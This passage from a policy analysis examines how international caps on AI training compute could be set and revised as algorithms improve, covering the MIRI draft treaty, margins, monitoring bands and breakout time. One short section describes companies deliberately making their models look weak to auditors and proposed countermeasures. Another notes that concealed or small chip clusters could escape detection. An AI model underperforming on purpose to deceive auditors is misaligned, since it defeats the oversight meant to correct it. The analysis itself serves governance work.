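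Enforcement also becomes harder as the cap falls. MIRI points out that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the technologies a treaty would need most are the least developed. Power use can reveal a large data centre, but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Chips with secure counters for their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread.

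An unenforceable cap is not necessarily worse than a higher one. If someone secretly performs a run of 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^21, a cap of 10^24 would have allowed the same run openly. The tighter cap is worse if it makes inspectors divide their attention among thousands of small sites and miss a large one, or if it drives states out of the agreement. Raising the margin from the 95th to the 99th percentile reduces the chance of a shortfall by 4 percentage points. If the stricter limit raised the chance of the agreement collapsing by the same amount, and a collapse were as dangerous as a shortfall, the extra margin would bring no net benefit.

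### How far the tail rule depends on guesses

The tail rule is only as reliable as the forecast's upper percentiles, which depend heavily on judgements about AI-run research. Lowering the probability of a tripling in progress from 20% to 8% cuts the two-year margin at the 90th percentile by more than 2 orders of magnitude. That is a larger change than moving from the median to the 90th percentile on the trend alone.

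Sea-level forecasters have the same difficulty. Hunter's second projection, with a mean rise of 1 metre, gives an average allowance of 1.440 metres, more than twice the 0.686 metres from the first. Hunter thought it was unclear which projection was more appropriate. The variance term could not settle the choice between them, because it accounts for uncertainty within a projection but not for the chance that the projection itself is wrong.

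Buchanan and colleagues offer a way to allow for doubts about the forecast. They give it a weight β, between 0 and 1, and assign the remaining weight to a worst case:

adjusted probability = β × forecast + (1 − β) × worst case

If negotiators applied this to a margin at the 90th percentile, using Ho's guess and some much faster worst case, the margin would rise from 3.4 OOM to 3.8 with 95% confidence in the forecast, or to 4.5 with 91% confidence. At 90% or below, the margin would have to cover the worst case itself, however extreme. Buchanan and colleagues used the 99.9th percentile of their sea-level forecast as the worst case and found it similar to other published estimates of what was physically plausible. Forecasters of AI progress have no comparable body of physical research to draw on.

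The choice of a particular extreme percentile depends on these guesses, but the case for a margin above the median requires only that a margin that is too small does more harm than one that is too large by the same amount. Published forecasts support the 90th percentile of the present trend, but a 99th percentile, or a 90th that includes acceleration, mostly reflects assumptions about events that nobody has observed.

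### What an even chance of shortfall means

The central rule is less sensitive to the forecast's tail, but it gives the cap about an even chance of permitting dangerous training before the next revision. In the rule's defense, many of these failures would be brief. With Ho's guess and a two-year interval, the chance that progress has used up the margin is 27% after 18 months and 50% after two years, so nearly half the failures would begin in the last six months. However, the average shortfall among the failures at the end of the two years would be about 0.9 OOM, so the cap would permit runs with about seven times the compute needed for dangerous training.

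A shortfall would lead to catastrophe only if someone trained a model close to the limit and that model escaped control or reached people who misused it. If one shortfall in twenty led to catastrophe, the risk per interval would be 2.5% under the central rule and 0.5% under the 90th-percentile rule. Over five independent intervals, the risk would be about 12% and 2.5%, respectively. Few governments would knowingly accept a 12% risk of an irreversible catastrophe unless they expected the tighter cap to cause comparable harm.

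Revising the cap more often would reduce the risk without lowering the initial cap. A margin of 2 OOM has an even chance of failing within two years, but only about a 3% chance of failing within one. If negotiators could reliably lower the cap every year by enough to restore the 2 OOM margin, they would get better protection than a margin set at the 90th percentile gives over two years, with an initial cap about 25 times as high.

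## What do published cap proposals allow for, and how can the margin be revised?

Frequent revision can replace part of the margin only if someone has the power to lower the cap and the evidence to justify lowering it. Published proposals start the cap at widely different levels, and only some of their reasoning concerns algorithmic progress.

### Four prohibition levels

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* lists prohibition levels for three other proposals: 10^25 FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 for both *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. In *Close the Gates* (2023), Aguirre argued that people should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. A later edition includes Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation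 of a gate closure*, which confirms the 10^27 FLOP training limit and adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the proposed cap levels but not the rates of progress or the margins behind them. The table below compares each level to the largest training run with a published estimate in 2025 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) and to the danger level assumed in the earlier examples (10^27 FLOP).

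| Cap | Distance from the largest 2025 run | Margin if danger begins at 10^27 FLOP | Time the margin lasts at 10x per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.7 OOM below | 3 OOM | 3 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 OOM below | 2 OOM | 2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.3 OOM above | none | none |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves a margin only if danger begins at a higher level of compute. If it begins at 10^28 FLOP, the margin is a factor of 10, which algorithmic progress of 10x per year would use up in a year. Both proposals with this cap also require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, so regulators who saw algorithms improving could refuse licences for the largest runs without changing the cap.

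The proposals also differ on who would set the first limit. In Aguirre's example, the US executive branch would start by asking companies to stop any run that might exceed the limit. The request would cover every company based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. Talks with other countries would follow, so one government could set the first limit without waiting for a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* refers to "agreed safety thresholds" and concentrates on how to enforce them through controls on chips, clusters and supply chains.

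### The buffer in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained at that level to be safe with mid-2025 algorithms, and because they want "a buffer against algorithmic progress". They do not say how large the buffer is or how long it should last.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress, 3x per year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. MIRI repeats this figure in its explanation of the thresholds, but adds that more recent data appear to show a much faster trend. It also expects one to two years to pass before the agreement takes effect. The draft therefore allows for both progress and delay, but does not quantify the allowance for either.

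The cap and the largest run of 2025 differ by a factor of 500, or 2.7 OOM, which gives a rough idea of how much progress the buffer could absorb. The table shows how many years of progress that represents, and how much of it remains if the agreement takes one or two years to enter into force.

| Progress rate | Years of progress in 2.7 OOM | Left after a one-year delay | Left after a two-year delay |
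|---|---|---|---|
| 3x per year | 5.7 | 2.2 OOM | 1.7 OOM |
| 10x per year | 2.7 | 1.7 OOM | 0.7 OOM |
| 50x per year | 1.6 | 1.0 OOM | −0.7 OOM |

If algorithmic progress is 50x per year, then after a two-year delay a run at the cap could already produce a better model than the largest run of 2025 did. At 3x per year, most of the gap between the two runs would remain.

These figures measure how far the cap is below the frontier, rather than how far it is below the compute needed to train a dangerous model. MIRI believes that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. If so, training a dangerous model took more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the algorithms of that time, and the margin was at least 2.7 OOM. If it took 10^29 FLOP, for example, the margin was 5 OOM. But if the largest models were already dangerous in ways nobody had noticed, the margin was smaller than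 2.7 OOM.

The draft also leaves open a risk that the cap on new runs does not cover. Developers may keep training models that existed before the agreement, as long as they add no more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. They think it is feasible to stop people from making large modifications to these models, but not from using them.

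A developer who starts from an existing model does not have to make up the 2.7 OOM. In the example where danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, the largest model of 2025 is only 0.3 OOM short, a factor of two. A new post-training method worth more than a doubling of training compute could close that gap with far less than 10^23 FLOP. The gains from early reasoning models make this plausible. The restriction to approved techniques would help only for additional training above 10^22 FLOP.

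### The monitored band

The draft permits supervised training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers must first submit their code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the data centre, must then approve each run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or demand changes. An international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause a run or a whole class of runs if the model shows worrying abilities.

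This lets either country lower the cap in practice, though the draft does not describe it as a way of revising the cap. If American or Chinese inspectors refuse every run above 10^23 FLOP, the cap is in effect 10^23. They could lower it as far as 10^22 FLOP, which would add 2 orders of magnitude of margin, or two years of progress at 10x per year. A country could also misuse this power to hold back a rival's harmless projects.

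Nobody reviews runs below 10^22 FLOP, so refusals cannot lower the cap below that level. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that may operate without monitoring, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues say that models trained at this scale have so far appeared harmless, but that better algorithms could change that.

### Who may change the cap

The draft makes its FLOP thresholds easier to change than its main provisions. Experience with other treaties supports this choice. According to Scher and colleagues, states have never amended the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) or the Outer Space Treaty. They have instead adapted the NPT through conferences every five years and supplemented the Outer Space Treaty with new treaties. If states could lower a compute cap only by formal amendment, they would probably leave it unchanged.

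Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and each member has a veto. All parties also meet to review how the agreement is working, first three years after it begins and then every three years. Scher and colleagues accept that this interval may be too long for AI.

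The emergency power is fast enough, because at 10x per year algorithms improve by less than 0.1 OOM in 30 days. The veto is more of a problem, because a fixed cap becomes less strict every year as algorithms improve, so a rule that blocks change in both directions favours relaxation. Scher and colleagues value the consensus requirement because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But if the United States wants to lower the cap and China does not, the old cap returns after 30 days, and American inspectors can then only refuse individual runs.

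The margin would need to be large if the council acted only at the review conferences. With Ho's guess of 10x per year, three years of progress would use up 3.0 orders of magnitude of the margin at the median and 5.1 at the 90th percentile. In the example where danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 would have only a 50% chance of lasting until the first conference, even if the danger level had not fallen during the negotiations.

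A regulator that lowers the cap also has to make chip operators comply with it. *Keep the Future Human* describes hardware that would need a new licence after each small amount of training. The regulator could then enforce the lower cap by withholding the next licence, provided developers could not tamper with the chips.

### Lowering the cap on a timetable

Negotiators could avoid the veto by writing future reductions into the agreement. Suppose the cap falls by c OOM per year while algorithms improve by g. The margin left after t years is

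m − (g − c) × t

The margin never runs out if the cap falls at least as fast as the danger level. Otherwise it lasts m/(g − c) years.

With a margin of 2 OOM and a cap that falls by 1 OOM per year, the margin stays at 2 OOM if algorithmic progress is 10x per year. If progress is 50x per year, the margin lasts 2.9 years, compared with 1.2 years under a fixed cap. If progress is only 2x per year, the cap after three years is 2.1 OOM lower than needed to preserve the original margin.

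If the parties disagree, the cap stays where it is under the draft, but under a timetable the next reduction goes ahead. Governments that wanted a higher cap would then have to show that progress had been slow. This should make a shortfall less likely, although it also gives a government whose companies are losing business a reason to leave the agreement.

No timetable can keep lowering the cap at these rates for long. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls tenfold each year reaches 10^22 FLOP after two years. The draft has no monitoring below that level, so the parties would have to start inspecting smaller runs and smaller groups of chips to enforce any further cut.

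### How far the cap can fall

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett treats algorithmic progress as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. As dangerous models come to need less compute, he says, governments have to lower the cap for monitored data centres, and small, unmonitored groups of chips eventually become sufficient. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, he thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot forget a published method.

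The draft's figures show when the second effect might begin. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, algorithms have to improve by 3.3 OOM before a year on those chips is enough. That takes 6.9 years at 3x per year (the lowest rate Barnett cites), 3.3 years at 10x, and 1.9 years at 60x (the highest). After that, a lower cap would give little protection unless inspectors could also find groups of 16 chips or fewer.

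Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. Keeping models below the danger level is a different goal. Better algorithms start to make permitted models more capable as soon as the cap takes effect, but a large margin can keep those models below the danger level for years. With a margin of half an OOM, they could reach that level soon after they start to improve, because progress of 60x per year would use up the margin in little more than three months.

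Hidden facilities limit how far negotiators can lower the cap, and they do so sooner than the legal threshold suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably identify data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or an office building, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, which used public images and assumed that the owner was not trying to hide anything. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities, but concealment could make even large ones harder to find. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and 100 reach it in four months. If negotiators lower the cap to 10^23, the facility with 100 H100s can break it in 12 days.

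### Measuring whether the rate has changed

The alternative to a timetable is to measure progress and adjust the cap accordingly. The draft outlines this approach. The technical body may test any declared model, partly to learn what developers can achieve with different amounts of compute, and may use the results to propose new thresholds. It would also watch for better ways of using old models, because a new prompting method can improve a model's abilities without further training.

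The most useful measurement holds compute fixed, as the cap does. Each year the technical body could train a set of models with the best methods and data it knew of, then find how much less compute they needed to match the previous year's models. It would have to run these tests itself, because developers in the monitored band may use only approved techniques and their models would not show what a newer method could do.

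Several observations would suggest that progress had left the range the negotiators had assumed:

- The compute needed for a fixed set of tasks falls faster than the top of the forecast range.
- One new method gives several times the expected yearly gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone gave 7.2x, or about two years of progress at 3x per year.
- A model trained under the cap matches a pre-agreement model well before the forecast date.
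- AI systems take over research tasks that people did when the cap began, and the measured rate rises soon afterwards.

A measurement showing slow algorithmic progress is harder to interpret than one showing fast progress, because the best methods may be hidden in secret projects. Negotiators should therefore want more evidence before they relax a cap than before they tighten it.

### What one year of data is worth

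This example shows how far a year's measurement should move the forecast. It starts from Ho's guess, a normal distribution with a median of 1.0 OOM per year and a standard deviation of 0.545. After a year, the technical body measures progress of y OOM, with a standard error of 0.5 OOM, or a factor of about three. The standard error is assumed, but the spread of published estimates suggests a much smaller one would be optimistic.

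If the true rate is constant and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best new forecast is a weighted average. Each number counts in proportion to one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives

new median = 0.46 × 1.0 + 0.54 × y

The new standard deviation is 0.37, whatever the measurement shows.

| Measured progress in the first year | New median | New 80% interval | Two-year margin, central rule | Two-year margin, 90th percentile |
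|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 10x | 2x–50x | 2.0 OOM | 3.4 OOM |
| 3x (0.5 OOM) | 5x | 2x–16x | 1.5 OOM | 2.4 OOM |
| 10x (1.0 OOM) | 10x | 3x–30x | 2.0 OOM | 2.9 OOM |
| 32x (1.5 OOM) | 19x | 6x–55x | 2.5 OOM | 3.5 OOM |

A measurement that exactly matches the forecast leaves the central margin unchanged but reduces the tail margin by about half an order of magnitude (OOM). A year of fast algorithmic progress raises the central margin by half an OOM but barely changes the tail margin, because the effects of the higher median and the narrower range nearly cancel out.

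The cap can fall even when the margin shrinks, because the danger level has fallen in the meantime. Suppose danger began at 10^27 FLOP and the first cap followed the 90th-percentile rule, at 4 × 10^23. A new cap that has to hold for two more years must cover three years of progress from the original danger level. After a measurement of 3x, the new cap would be about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a small reduction from the first. It would be about 4 × 10^22 after 10x and 6 × 10^21 after 32x.

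Measurement is more useful when progress might have accelerated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rate tripled on the day the cap began and an 80% chance that it stayed on trend. With the same measurement error, a result above 1.95 OOM, or about 90x, has a 10% chance on trend and a 73% chance after a tripling. Such a result would raise the probability of acceleration from 20% to about 65%. A lower result would reduce it to about 7%. In the earlier tables, lowering this probability from 20% to 8% cut the two-year margin at the 90th percentile by more than 2 OOM, several times the reduction from the narrower forecast here.

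The trigger has to allow for error. If negotiators treated any result above 50x, the top of Ho's interval, as a sign of acceleration, they would get a false alarm 17% of the time.

Waiting a year could also be too slow, since a tripled rate would use up 3 OOM by then. More frequent tests find a change sooner but measure the rate less precisely. Over two months, algorithms improve by 0.17 OOM on trend and 0.5 OOM after a tripling, and an error of 0.5 OOM would hide that difference. To tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence, the technical body would need to cut the error to about 0.15 OOM, perhaps by repeating the same tests with the same training set-up so that some of the errors cancel.

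### Setting the limit by breakout time

A limit can also be based on how long governments need to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get a bomb, at a year or more. For AI, the equivalent is the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. One version of this approach, from September 2026, calls for at least two to three years, so that governments would still have a year if the forecast were badly wrong.

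For a developer who respects the cap, breakout time is the margin divided by the progress rate. A target of three years at 10x per year therefore requires a margin of 3 OOM. In the earlier forecast with a 20% chance that progress triples, the 90th percentile was 3.0 OOM per year, so this margin also has about a 90% chance of meeting the one-year minimum.

A developer could break the cap using existing chips and algorithms. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a tenth, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 12 days. Limiting how many chips anyone may hold would lengthen both times, but lowering the cap would not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips might leave other countries too little time to intervene. If governments shut down the chips and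 the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would also lose the use of existing AI.

Breakout time covers changes that a FLOP cap misses. If someone published a much more efficient algorithm, the authorities could withdraw the most capable permitted model, reduce the number of chips per owner or lower the cap. But nobody can observe breakout time directly, so the authorities would have to estimate it from the same uncertain rate of progress, along with guesses about how quickly a secret project could assemble chips and staff.

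### Adjusting compute to measured capabilities

The AI Futures Project would tie limits more closely to measurement, but its limits would apply to how companies divide their compute, not to the size of a training run. Auditors would measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If capabilities rose too fast, the government would raise the minimum shares of compute for outside customers and published safety research. The safety research share would start at about 5% and rise towards 25% once the rules had proved effective.

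This measures total progress from compute, algorithms and data. That suits a policy meant to control the overall pace, but regulators setting a cap on training compute would have to separate out the progress from algorithms and data.

Companies would have a reason to make their models look weak. To counter this, the AI Futures Project suggests including private tests, training models briefly on the tested tasks to reveal hidden ability, and using AI auditors to search a company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Governments in a treaty would have the same incentive and more power to hide what they were doing.

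Another option in the same proposal aims to slow algorithmic progress itself by letting companies use an AI model for their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to have little effect if AI does not speed up research much, and a larger one if it does. In the earlier example, allowing for a possible acceleration raised the two-year margin at the 90th percentile from 3.4 to 6.0 OOM but hardly changed the central one. If enforceable, the rule could therefore reduce the 90th-percentile margin while leaving the central one almost unchanged.
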